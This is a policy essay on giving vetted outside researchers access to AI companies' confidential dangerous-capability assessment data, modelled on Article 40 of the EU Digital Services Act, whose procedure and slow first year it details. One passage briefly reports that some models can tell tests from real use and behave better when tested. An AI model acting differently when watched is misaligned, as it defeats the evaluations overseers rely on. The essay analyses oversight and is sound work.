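# Vetted-Researcher Access to Confidential AI Assessment Data: The Digital Services Act as a Model

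## What AI safety assessments keep from outsiders, and the idea of vetted access

Under vetted-researcher access, a public authority approves outside researchers to study a company's internal data on confidential terms. The European Union has such a system for the largest online platforms and search engines under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), and researchers have been able to apply since October 2025. One proposal would give outsiders a similar right to see how AI companies test their most capable models for danger. Governments, customers and other researchers rely on the results of those tests, but most of them see only the company's own summary.

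### From the test to the published verdict

A dangerous capability assessment asks whether a model could seriously help someone cause a severe harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, or cause one itself. In an invented example, a company wants to know whether its model could help a science graduate make a known virus. Its staff write a protocol that sets out 200 questions, the tools the model may use, how graders will mark the answers, and what score would be worrying. The model answers the questions, probably several times, and each attempt produces a transcript. Graders turn the transcripts into item-level results, with one mark per question. Someone then writes an internal report that uses the marks to judge the risk, perhaps with a colleague's dissent attached. If the law requires it, the company sends a version to a regulator. Finally, the company publishes a sentence saying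 that the model gives no meaningful help with known viruses.

The public now has a verdict but cannot redo the reasoning behind it. The rest of the material (the protocol, transcripts, marks and internal report) is assessment data. So is the unredacted filing, the full version of a document that the company gives to a regulator or keeps for one. Redaction means removing passages from that document before publication.

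Real summaries usually give more detail than the invented one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. In it, Anthropic treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, but judges that it cannot stand in for the rare specialists a team would need to develop new ones. The card names the tests and gives scores. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic regards anything above 0.80 as notable. On a multiple-choice virology test with images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. These scores are aggregates, so they do not show which questions the model got wrong, or how.

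The transcripts matter here because a model can score low either because it could not do the task or because it refused to. Refusals lowered some of Anthropic's biology results, so the company took several scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards. Readers of the card have to trust that this substitution worked.

The company may not have some of the records. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write several of these tests, shares one set of tasks with no outside body. When it runs private tests for developers, it reports only summary statistics and withholds the solutions and scoring information from them, so that nobody can tune a model to particular questions. A right to see the company's own files would presumably not cover that material.

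*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a short analysis on the forum LessWrong, shows the limits of public evidence even for outsiders sympathetic to the conclusion. The reviewers agreed that the model probably falls short of replacing rare specialists, but they noticed that much of the verdict depends on the opinions of possibly fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry. They also doubted one automated test, in which Anthropic compared the model with 57 human participants at modeling and designing RNA sequences. The humans had two to three hours each, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the resources, so the model might have scored higher with a bigger budget, but "it is difficult to be certain without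 more information." If Anthropic ran the test at other budgets, it has the answer. The reviewers asked for a third party to see all the non-public data behind the determination.

This is a mild case, and nothing in it suggests that the hidden data would overturn the verdict. Other reports leave more out. After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests. The checklist items include a sample question, the exact model version, the grading method, the result that would have changed the company's mind, and any notable disagreement over what the results mean. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI tested its o3 model on an open-ended version of a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols. The change probably made the test better, but without documentation an outsider cannot tell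 how the new score compares with the old ones.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three were weak on examples of test material and on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort used to draw out a model's best performance. These weaknesses appeared even in the reporting of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with automatic marking. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks are the only biology tests whose published results a reader can clearly interpret, and they made up only about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests and 50% of OpenAI's, against 80% of Google DeepMind's. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*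 (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims are the hardest for readers to reproduce, a pattern it calls an inversion. It says that when a company reports that outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons, the company almost never publishes the protocol or its reasons for the threshold.

Redaction also keeps information from outsiders. In the Risk Report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, one entry on the contents page reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic later had its own model, Claude, review the August 2026 edition, and published the result. That review criticized the company for cutting a whole incident when it could have published a more abstract account, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Some outsiders do see redacted material. *Updated Review of "Risks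 from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, drew on a copy with five passages that the public version lacks, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR had this material because Anthropic agreed to provide it.

### Three possible audiences

A company or a legislature can choose among three audiences for assessment data. One is the public, which gets whatever survives redaction.

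California and the EU now have laws that impose evaluation and reporting duties on the largest developers, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for the companies' staff. Some of what the companies write under those laws goes only to officials. Governments can also keep details of their own evaluations secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects that a new US federal framework for evaluating AI models will keep its criteria, its trusted partners and the reasoning behind its decisions from the public, so that no independent scholar can check it. Cato generally opposes this kind of regulation, but its objection does not depend on that.

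A group of accredited researchers sits between the two. They may read the confidential material, must protect it, and may publish their conclusions. AI companies have accepted something like this in principle. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025), sixteen companies promised public transparency except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Under the commitments, they should still share what they cannot publish, in more detail, with "trusted actors", including their home governments.

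*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, proposes who should see which parts of an evaluation. The research question, general method and main findings would be public. Detailed methods, full threat models (step-by-step accounts of how an attack might go) and close analysis of results would go to "trusted networks", which include government agencies, other developers and trusted members of the research community. Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private test sets would stay with the few parties who need them. The scheme is sensible, but the brief includes no procedure for researchers to apply for trusted status or to appeal if they are left out.

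Proposals for a middle audience differ on who should get access and how. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that independent experts from universities and civil society receive key safety information and advise both developers and governments. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends a programme with an independent mediator between researcher and company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer professional auditors with deep access to non-public information. An auditor examines the company against a standard, whereas a vetted researcher under the DSA investigates their own question, and a public authority, not the company, decides whether they qualify.

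### The case for a middle audience

The argument for vetted access starts from a problem with summaries, which is that a company summarizing its own safety assessments has reason to present them favorably. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from other industries, in which Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. These cases do not show that an AI company has done the same, but they do show why a reader might want more than the company's word, and little else is available at present. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that the companies produce or on assessors that they select.

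The main reason not to leave the checking to regulators is that they have few people who can do it. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped to set up the US government's AI safety work in 2023 recalls that more than 200 organisations joined its consortium, but the small team that should have tested models alongside the companies lacked the money and access to do so. By this account, the gap remains. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn against relying entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. Outside researchers would increase the number of people checking, and would ask questions that an official with a compliance checklist has no reason to ask.

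Full publication would solve both problems but create new ones. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker or draw attention to the possibility. Internal reports can reveal design choices that competitors would copy. Published test questions soon end up in training data, after which the test measures memorization. McCaslin and colleagues therefore suggest that companies leave hazardous details out of the public report, show them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement.

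Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the main drawbacks of outside access: a reader may leak secrets, an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next, and the company must use staff time for supervision. They think ordinary safeguards such as non-disclosure agreements, expiring accounts, logs of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the company's premises can handle most of this. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, since a company picks its buyers and hackers, or at least signs a contract with them willingly. A researcher sent by an authority is less welcome, and the company has more reason to contest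 the visit.

Confidential review still requires the public to trust someone, because the public cannot see the transcripts. If a researcher reads them and reports that the verdict is sound, the public must take the researcher's word instead of the company's. This is an improvement only if the researcher is competent, independent and free to report bad news. Vishwarupe and colleagues try to reduce this problem by tying the strength of a company's claims to how its evidence can be reviewed. Evidence that a confidential panel has examined could support a strong but qualified claim if the company also publishes a summary, its reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the panel saw. If even confidential review is impossible, the company could still describe its evidence but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold.

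### Reading, querying and inspecting

"Access" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people often switch between them. It can mean reading documents and data about a model and its tests. It can mean sending the model prompts and studying the answers, which specialists call black-box access. Or it can mean inspecting the model's internals, such as the numerical activity inside the network while it produces an answer. Grey-box access gives a partial view, while white-box access allows full inspection and also lets the evaluator retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues separate information about a model from access to the model because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of the other.

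Querying can uncover an ability that the company never tested for, which reading would not show. Some models can tell a test from real use and behave better when tested, so their answers alone may mislead. This has made inspection more pressing, and Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, asks for white-box access for this reason. Reading shows what the company did, what it found and whether its public account matches.

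Access here mainly means reading assessment data, which can be very raw. For example, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after three security incidents during tests of its models. Rep. Casar, a US congressman, has had to ask for records of those runs twice by letter. In the follow-up letter, his office complains that the company has still not fully answered questions about which models and types of test the runs cover, what prompts the models received and what their reasoning traces (the model's written working) show.

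### The Digital Services Act as a model

The DSA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, governs how online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces deal with illegal content, what they must disclose, and how they protect their users' rights. Its heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission enforces the Act against these services together with national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain that researchers used to depend on whatever the platforms chose to offer, and that lawmakers wanted independent study of systemic risks. In the DSA, these are society-wide harms such as damage to elections, public health or fundamental rights.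 Global Partners Digital's *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the aim as correcting an old imbalance of information between platforms, regulators and society. The resulting clause, Article 40, covers non-public data as well as public posts. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, this includes internal documentation. The coordinators, rather than the platforms, vet the researchers.

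On paper, that is close to what critics of AI safety summaries want. Whether it would work for AI depends on how well the DSA has worked in practice, including whether applicants actually receive data, and on how closely an AI company's assessment data resembles a social network's data. The practical questions for the cases are therefore who decides whether outsiders get the evidence behind a company's account of its own risks, what those outsiders receive, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes.

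## How Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to internal data

### Research by permission

A group of academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election depended on the consent of Meta, which owns both services. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money for themselves. They controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

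Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership independently for three years and attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the studies were trustworthy but the arrangement was not a model for others because it was "independence by permission". Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal commitment. The academics could check code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but they never held raw data on individual users. They also could not design and test new features. Meta influenced the order of publication by recommending that the team first finish the experiments that Meta's own researchers expected to show the smallest effects. Wagner did not call this manipulation, since experiments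 are also the quickest studies to analyse.

Researchers working on one paper asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, and that another paper in the project was using some. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what else was possible. Wagner could not tell whether that had happened here or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Either way, no outside authority could overrule Meta's refusal.

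*Access to data for research*, which mapped 16 adopted and proposed EU digital laws, found almost no strong access rights specifically for researchers, with Article 40 as the notable exception.

### Regulators, the public record and vetted access

The article's 13 paragraphs, as Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces them, create three routes to a platform's data.

Under paragraphs 1 to 3, regulators (the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator of the platform's home country) can demand the data they need to check whether the platform complies with the DSA, and may use it only for that purpose. They can also require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, which researchers have no equivalent right to do.

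Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can already see on the platform. The Austrian regulator, KommAustria, gives public posts, reactions and aggregate reach figures as examples. Researchers apply directly to the company, which must give access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Applicants don't need a university post, so non-profit groups can use this route. Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025) contrasts this route with the "slow, careful process" for internal data.

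Paragraphs 4 to 11 govern that slower process, called vetted access. The European Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. A delegated act is a law the Commission writes to fill in the details of a larger one. It has binding articles and a preamble of numbered recitals, which guide interpretation but impose no duties. Several of the passages most useful to researchers are in the recitals.

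### The seven conditions

Article 40(8) obliges the coordinator to grant vetted status, for one specified project, to applicants who show that they meet seven conditions.

1. They belong to a research organisation, as the EU's copyright directive defines the term. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), the Irish coordinator's guidance for applicants, this may include a civil society group that does scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission. Journalists, freelancers and corporate research staff can apply, but they fail without such an affiliation.
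2. They are independent from commercial interests. Openness about a conflict does not cure it, as Coimisiún na Meán makes clear. The delegated act asks for a declaration covering interests relevant to the specific project. Neither text settles whether past funding from a platform rules someone out.
3. They disclose who funds the research. The Commission expects the funder's name, the amount, the duration and whether the money has already been awarded.
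4. They can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data, and they describe the measures they have taken.
5. They need the data, and the period of access, for the research, and neither goes beyond what the research requires. Applicants who could get the same data elsewhere must explain why that source will not do, for example because the data are unreliable.
6. The research serves the purposes of the DSA. It must help people to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what a platform has done to reduce them.
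7. They commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

The commitment to publish is subject only to the platform's users' rights under data protection law. Article 40 does not mention any right for the platform to approve or delay a paper.

The sixth condition may be the hardest to predict because "systemic risk" is a vague term. In *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, van de Kerkhof (2025) points out that access depends on how one national regulator interprets the term. For most large platforms, including those of Meta, Google, X and TikTok, that regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

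Article 40 sets no conditions on nationality or location, so a university in Brazil could apply as long as it studies risks inside the EU. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) welcome this openness in *Time To Deliver* but expect many researchers outside the EU to need a strong European partner. Van de Kerkhof worries that universities under political pressure might hand personal data to their governments. The delegated act does little to address this concern. Recital 10 lets a coordinator take extra time where sharing data might threaten the security of the EU, but it gives no test for rejecting such an application.

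### What counts as data

Suppose researchers at a Dutch university suspect a video platform of steering teenagers towards videos about self-harm. They want a sample of viewing histories and the results of any trial in which the platform tested a gentler recommendation system before deciding whether to release it.

Both requests have support in recital 13 of the delegated act, where the European Commission gives examples of data that researchers can request. The list includes:

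- users' profiles and networks, what individuals saw and how they reacted
- data behind personal recommendations and targeted advertising, including advertising prices
- tests of new features before deployment, including the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions to different users and compares what they do
- records of content moderation, including changelogs
- prices and quantities of goods sold through the service

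The Commission calls these "current examples" and expects the list to change. The pre-deployment tests are the listed item most similar to an AI company's assessment data, because they record what a company learned about a product before releasing it.

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that this gap helps the platforms. A floating signifier is a term without a fixed meaning, which rival groups try to define in their own way. Annabell examined the legal texts, the data catalogues that platforms began to publish in November 2025, and ten submissions to the consultation on the draft delegated act, which together covered 15 of the 25 designated services. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Accepting both positions would have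 left coordinators with little to request. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create data they do not already have, for instance by building new logging systems.

Annabell complains more broadly that these definitions suit computational research and disadvantage scholars who work with documents, interviews and other qualitative material. The same gap would matter to anyone who wants to read a company's internal reports as well as its databases. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, include internal documentation in the right of access, but van de Kerkhof finds it unclear whether the right covers policy documents or characteristics that a platform has inferred about its users. Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may request "any type of data" that meets the conditions, which supports the wider reading,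 although its guidance is not binding. Test results and changelogs are probably covered because recital 13 names them, but the text does not settle whether researchers can request a memo in which staff argue over what a test means.

### Asking for data you cannot see

The Dutch researchers must specify the data they want, but they do not know what the platform keeps. *The Great Data Standoff*, by Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, describes this as a standoff between platforms that expect specific requests and researchers who cannot know all the data that platforms process internally. The academics who worked with Meta had much the same problem with network data.

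As a remedy, Article 6(4) of the delegated act requires each platform to publish a data catalogue that describes the data researchers can request and how the data are structured, and suggests terms of access. The catalogue should cover data on the risks that the platform has identified in its own annual assessments, and the platform must update it regularly. Van de Kerkhof compares the catalogue to a restaurant menu. It need not be complete, and researchers may request data that it does not list, but they may not know what else the platform has.

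The early catalogues differ widely. In Annabell's comparison, the fashion retailer Zalando offered the widest range, including A/B tests and moderation documents. Meta and Google linked to existing datasets and interfaces, while TikTok, Amazon and Temu published tables of mostly quantitative measures. Because each platform writes its own catalogue, researchers are most likely to miss the material that the platform would prefer not to list.

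The fifth condition makes this worse, because an applicant must show that the data are necessary and proportionate, which is hard to do for data that might not exist. *Seeing in the dark* argues that broad data about how a whole system behaves can count as necessary, because a narrower reading would defeat the purpose of the article. That seems right given the article's purpose, but each coordinator will have to decide how broad a request to accept.

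### From application to reasoned request

The table shows the steps of a request, from the catalogue to the data. "Home coordinator" here means the coordinator in the researchers' country. "Deciding coordinator" means the one in the country where the platform has its main EU establishment or legal representative, which the law calls the Digital Services Coordinator of establishment.

| Step | Who acts | Rule | Time limit |
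|---|---|---|---|
| Publish data catalogue and suggested terms | Platform | Delegated act, Art. 6(4) | Regular updates |
| Apply through the EU portal | Researchers | DSA, Art. 40(8); delegated act, Arts. 3 and 8 | None |
| Give an initial assessment, if researchers apply at home | Home coordinator | DSA, Art. 40(9) | None of its own |
| Issue a reasoned request, or explain why not | Deciding coordinator | Delegated act, Art. 7 | 80 working days from application, extendable |
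| Publish an overview of the request | Deciding coordinator | Delegated act, Art. 11 | On issuing the request |
| Ask for an amendment | Platform | DSA, Art. 40(5) | 15 days from receipt |
| Decide on the amendment | Deciding coordinator | DSA, Art. 40(6) | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | Delegated act, Art. 13(1) | 5 working days from that decision |
| Agree on a mediator and begin | Platform and deciding coordinator | Delegated act, Art. 13(4) | 20 working days |
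| Complete mediation | All parties | Delegated act, Art. 13(9) | At most 40 working days |
| Give access | Platform | DSA, Art. 40(4); delegated act, Art. 10 | Date set in the request |
| Confirm that access has begun | Platform | Delegated act, Art. 15(1) | 3 working days |

If the platform is based in Ireland, the Dutch researchers can apply either to the Dutch coordinator or directly to the Irish one, Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply through the coordinator in their own country because the Irish regulator expects many applications. It also tells applicants to check first whether public data would meet their needs. The Dutch coordinator would give an opinion on whether the researchers meet the seven conditions, and the Irish coordinator would consider that opinion but make the decision itself. The 80 working days start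 when the researchers submit the application, whichever coordinator receives it, so the Dutch assessment leaves the Irish coordinator less time to decide.

The European Commission's 2024 draft gave coordinators five working days to check that an application was complete and 21 more to issue the request. The final limit is about three times as long, and a coordinator can extend it by giving reasons and a new date. The delegated act sets no maximum for the extension.

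The coordinator can consult independent experts before deciding, and again if the platform later asks for changes. The experts must declare that they have no ties to the platform or the applicants. Their advice could matter a good deal, since a media regulator may not know whether a particular dataset would expose a security flaw.

If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the platform a reasoned request, which legally instructs it to provide the data. The request describes the project and the data, sets the dates on which access must begin and end, and specifies the access modalities, meaning the technical, legal and organisational terms. The coordinator then publishes an overview on the portal. It does not publish rejected applications, so other researchers cannot see which applications failed or why. Rejected applicants learn the reasons and can apply again.

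### When the platform objects

Article 40 allows a platform to request amendments on two grounds. It can argue that it does not have access to the data, or that giving access would lead to significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

A platform that objects must propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the research. If the platform says it lacks access to the data, the coordinator checks whether it has backed up the claim and whether the problem is permanent. The data may not exist, for example, or encryption may prevent the company from reading them. If the platform says access would create vulnerabilities, the coordinator weighs how likely and how serious the harm is, and how far the access terms already reduce it. The coordinator can also ask the researchers for information,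 but it must still decide within 15 days if they do not answer.

Van de Kerkhof notes that neither the coordinator nor the researcher has much opportunity to verify a platform's objection. The platform knows its own systems far better than they do, so it would be hard for them to disprove a claim that it doesn't have a dataset. The coordinator has a separate power to demand data for checking compliance and might use it to test a suspicious denial, but the delegated act does not connect the two procedures.

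A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator can decline, and may invite the researchers to take part. Any party can end the mediation at any time. If the parties reach an agreement, the coordinator takes it into account and can change the request. If they don't, the original decision stands.

On the wording of the delegated act alone, a platform's deadline for complying continues to run during mediation. When the coordinator rules on an amendment, it tells the platform its decision and, where relevant, sets a new period for complying. Neither Article 13 nor the rest of the act suspends that period once mediation begins. Yet the Commission wrote that mediation needs time limits so that it does not prolong the process indefinitely, which implies that some delay is expected. After a failed mediation, the decision serves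 as the basis for "further steps in the process", which suggests that those steps wait until mediation ends. In practice, a coordinator that agrees to mediate will probably not insist on the data in the meantime.

Estimates of the maximum length of the process differ. Van de Kerkhof counts 150 working days: 80 for the decision, 30 for the amendment and 40 for mediation. Seiling and colleagues add 25 days for requesting mediation and choosing a mediator, which makes 175, or close to nine months by their reckoning. Both treat the two 15-day amendment periods as working days, although Article 40 refers only to "days", so the true figure may be slightly lower. Neither total includes an extension by the coordinator, a court case, or the time the platform needs to prepare the data. A doctoral student or a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract would have to plan around a wait of this length.

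Platforms can also go to court before, during or after mediation. According to Coimisiún na Meán, the DSA and the delegated act give them no express right to refuse or appeal a reasoned request. National law may still provide one. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by Matheson, a law firm that advises on the Irish process, suggests that a platform which thinks a researcher should get no data may need to use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which have short deadlines. The amendment procedure would not help such a platform, because neither ground for amendment lets it argue that the researcher should have failed the vetting.

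### How the law handles secrecy

Almost everything in a platform's internal records is commercially sensitive to some degree. If sensitivity alone could justify refusing a request, Article 40(4) would be nearly useless. The European Commission therefore wrote in recital 21 that commercial considerations should not be a ground "to automatically refuse access", but a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, perhaps with extra security and confidentiality requirements. The Commission's 2024 draft had no such sentence and only told coordinators to take into account platforms' legitimate interests, including their trade secrets.

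The change helps researchers, though the word "automatically" leaves platforms some room to withhold data. Article 40 still allows a platform to offer different data instead of what the researchers requested, and a binding article takes precedence over a recital. The Dutch researchers might ask for the results of every test of the recommendation system and receive aggregate figures for a few of them. The coordinator would judge whether those figures are "appropriate and sufficient", as Article 40(6) requires.

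The coordinator has a range of access terms to choose from. For less sensitive material, the platform can transfer files or open an interface through which researchers download the data. For more sensitive material, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse data that they cannot take away. The platform or an outside company can run it. Under Article 9(5), the operator must document that it:

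- sets access conditions that limit unauthorised reading, copying, changing or removal
- gives each researcher an individual login that opens only the approved data
- keeps logs of access for as long as an audit requires
- provides enough computing power for the project
- checks that these measures work

These rules protect the data well, but they make researchers less independent if the platform is the operator, because it would then hold the logs of what its critics looked at. The delegated act does not address this, although a coordinator could presumably require an outside operator.

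Article 15(3), which recital 29 explains, also limits the conditions platforms can set. Where it may hinder the research, they cannot impose their own rules on storing, archiving, updating or deleting the data, or restrict standard analytical tools, unless the reasoned request contains those conditions. This is partly to let researchers combine the platform's data with other sources. However, the coordinator decides the terms, and van de Kerkhof observes that researchers have no formal role in that discussion beyond making suggestions in their application.

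Non-disclosure agreements are the most obvious threat to publication. The delegated act allows the coordinator to consider proposed agreements between the principal researcher and the platform when it sets the terms. *Feedback on the Draft Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, a submission to the consultation, asked the Commission to deal explicitly with agreements that restrict the publication of findings, but the final text contains no such rule. A contract that let the platform block a paper would conflict with the researcher's commitment to publish, so a careful coordinator ought to reject it. But each coordinator has to notice the clause, and might approve a milder one, such as a long review period before publication.

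Secrecy also limits what other scientists can check. Coimisiún na Meán tells vetted researchers that they may not share the data with peer reviewers or with colleagues outside the application. The Dutch researchers could publish a finding that the platform released a harmful recommendation system despite its own test results, but the journal's reviewers could not rerun the analysis on the original data. Another team that wanted to rerun it would have to submit its own application and wait for a decision.

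### Personal data

Viewing histories are personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, summarised the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft guidance on how the two laws fit together as saying that every use of personal data under the DSA still needs a valid basis in the GDPR. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, have no chapter on Article 40, so the delegated act's recitals remain the more direct guide. Recital 30 treats Article 40(4) as the platform's legal obligation to share what the reasoned request specifies. Researchers need their own basis, which recital 15 identifies as a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest. Sensitive information, such as data on health or political opinions,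 requires a further justification.

Under the board's guidelines, Digital Services Coordinators and data protection authorities should consult each other when their work overlaps, but the delegated act makes this optional for coordinators. An earlier version of the act would have required consultation for some transfers of data outside the EU. Van de Kerkhof sees dropping this requirement as a risk, but accepts that overworked privacy authorities could have slowed the process further.

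### Receiving the data, and losing access

When the platform opens access, it must also supply what researchers need to understand the data. Article 15(2) lists codebooks, which explain each field, along with changelogs and documentation of how the systems fit together. If a document would expose a serious weakness in the service, the platform must tell the coordinator and, where possible, offer other information instead. Researchers can't question the company as a regulator can. These explanations partly make up for that, but they cover only the data in the request.

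The permission is narrow. Researchers must apply again to use the same dataset for a second project, and a colleague who joins later must also apply. Coimisiún na Meán finds no explicit procedure for extending access, so a project that overruns needs a new application, which can take up to 80 working days to decide.

The coordinator can also end access early if it investigates and finds that a researcher no longer meets the seven conditions, for instance because they have taken a job that gives them a commercial interest in the results. It can act on information from third parties, presumably including complaints from the platform, but Article 40(10) leaves the decision to withdraw access with the coordinator. Before withdrawing access, it must let the researcher respond to its findings.

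## The first year of vetted access: applications, refusals and enforcement

Almost eleven months after applications opened, coordinators had no access to withdraw, because they had not yet granted any.

### Forty-nine applications and no approvals

The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and researchers expected the first decisions in late February 2026. On 19 May 2026, the Commission and a group of coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first data requests. Coordinators had received 49 applications by then, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most applicants wanted data from social media platforms, and they proposed to study risks including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites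 a Commission official who confirmed that no researcher had obtained access. The official said the rollout had been difficult at first but thought regulators were getting closer to a first approval.

Four months later there was still no approval. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports on a 16 September keynote by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to Weller, coordinators read applications very closely and go through several rounds with the researchers before they consider approval.

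Coordinators have 80 working days to decide. For an application filed on 19 May, that period ended around the second week of September. By the time Weller spoke, coordinators should have refused each of the 49 applications or extended its deadline, unless the researchers had withdrawn it. The number of refusals is not public, because the portal shows only successful requests. Matheson, writing some time after February 2026, knew of one reported refusal by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, which had not yet sent any platform a reasoned request.

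A platform can seek an amendment, request mediation or go to court only after a coordinator sends it a reasoned request. These later steps of the procedure therefore had no track record.

The number of applications is also surprisingly low. Before the portal opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, asked researchers about their plans and published the answers in its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). It ran the survey online from March to May 2025, sent it through research networks and encouraged recipients to pass it on. Of the 116 respondents, 82% worked at universities or similar institutions and 73% at organisations in the EU. Because 28% came from Ireland, the sample does not represent European researchers as a whole, and the regulator does not call the survey a formal scientific study.

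Coordinators received 49 applications from all researchers in almost seven months, about a ninth of the 448 that survey respondents alone had expected to file in the first six. The 103 respondents who planned to apply within the first year had expected to file 602 applications in total.

Some of the shortfall is probably due to optimism, since people who answer a survey about data access are keener than most. But the respondents also had worries, most often about secure funding (58%), the application process (47%) and compliance requirements (45%). Another 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying platforms. A fifth had no funding for the projects they were planning.

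Their plans also suggest that many had not thought about how they would receive sensitive data. Fifty-five percent expected to ask about a platform's systems or governance, the category closest to an AI company's assessment data. Two thirds thought an API, an interface through which software downloads data, would suit their research. Only a third expected to use a secure processing environment run by the platform, and another third expected to use one run by an outside party. Only 39% had access to such an environment. A coordinator may well require one for confidential material, so some of these projects would have needed redesigning.

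The survey also indicated that Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would have received 317 of the 448 applications expected in the first six months. It was the deciding coordinator for 15 of the 25 services then designated, and the seven services that respondents most wanted to study all have their EU base in Ireland. The regulator set up a dedicated team and staffed it with academics. The expected surge in applications did not occur, so on the evidence so far, volume alone does not explain the delay.

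### A refused request for TikTok data

The details of one refusal are public because the applicants wrote about it. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe an application that they and a colleague filed on the day the portal opened. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, studies how money drives commercial and political content on social media.

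The team studied the Romanian presidential election of 2024, in which hidden influencer marketing and political live streams on TikTok seem to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The Commission had opened its own investigation into TikTok and election risks in December 2024. The team wanted to measure the risks from paid political content, examine how openly people disclosed the payments, and see how TikTok and its users applied the platform's community guidelines.

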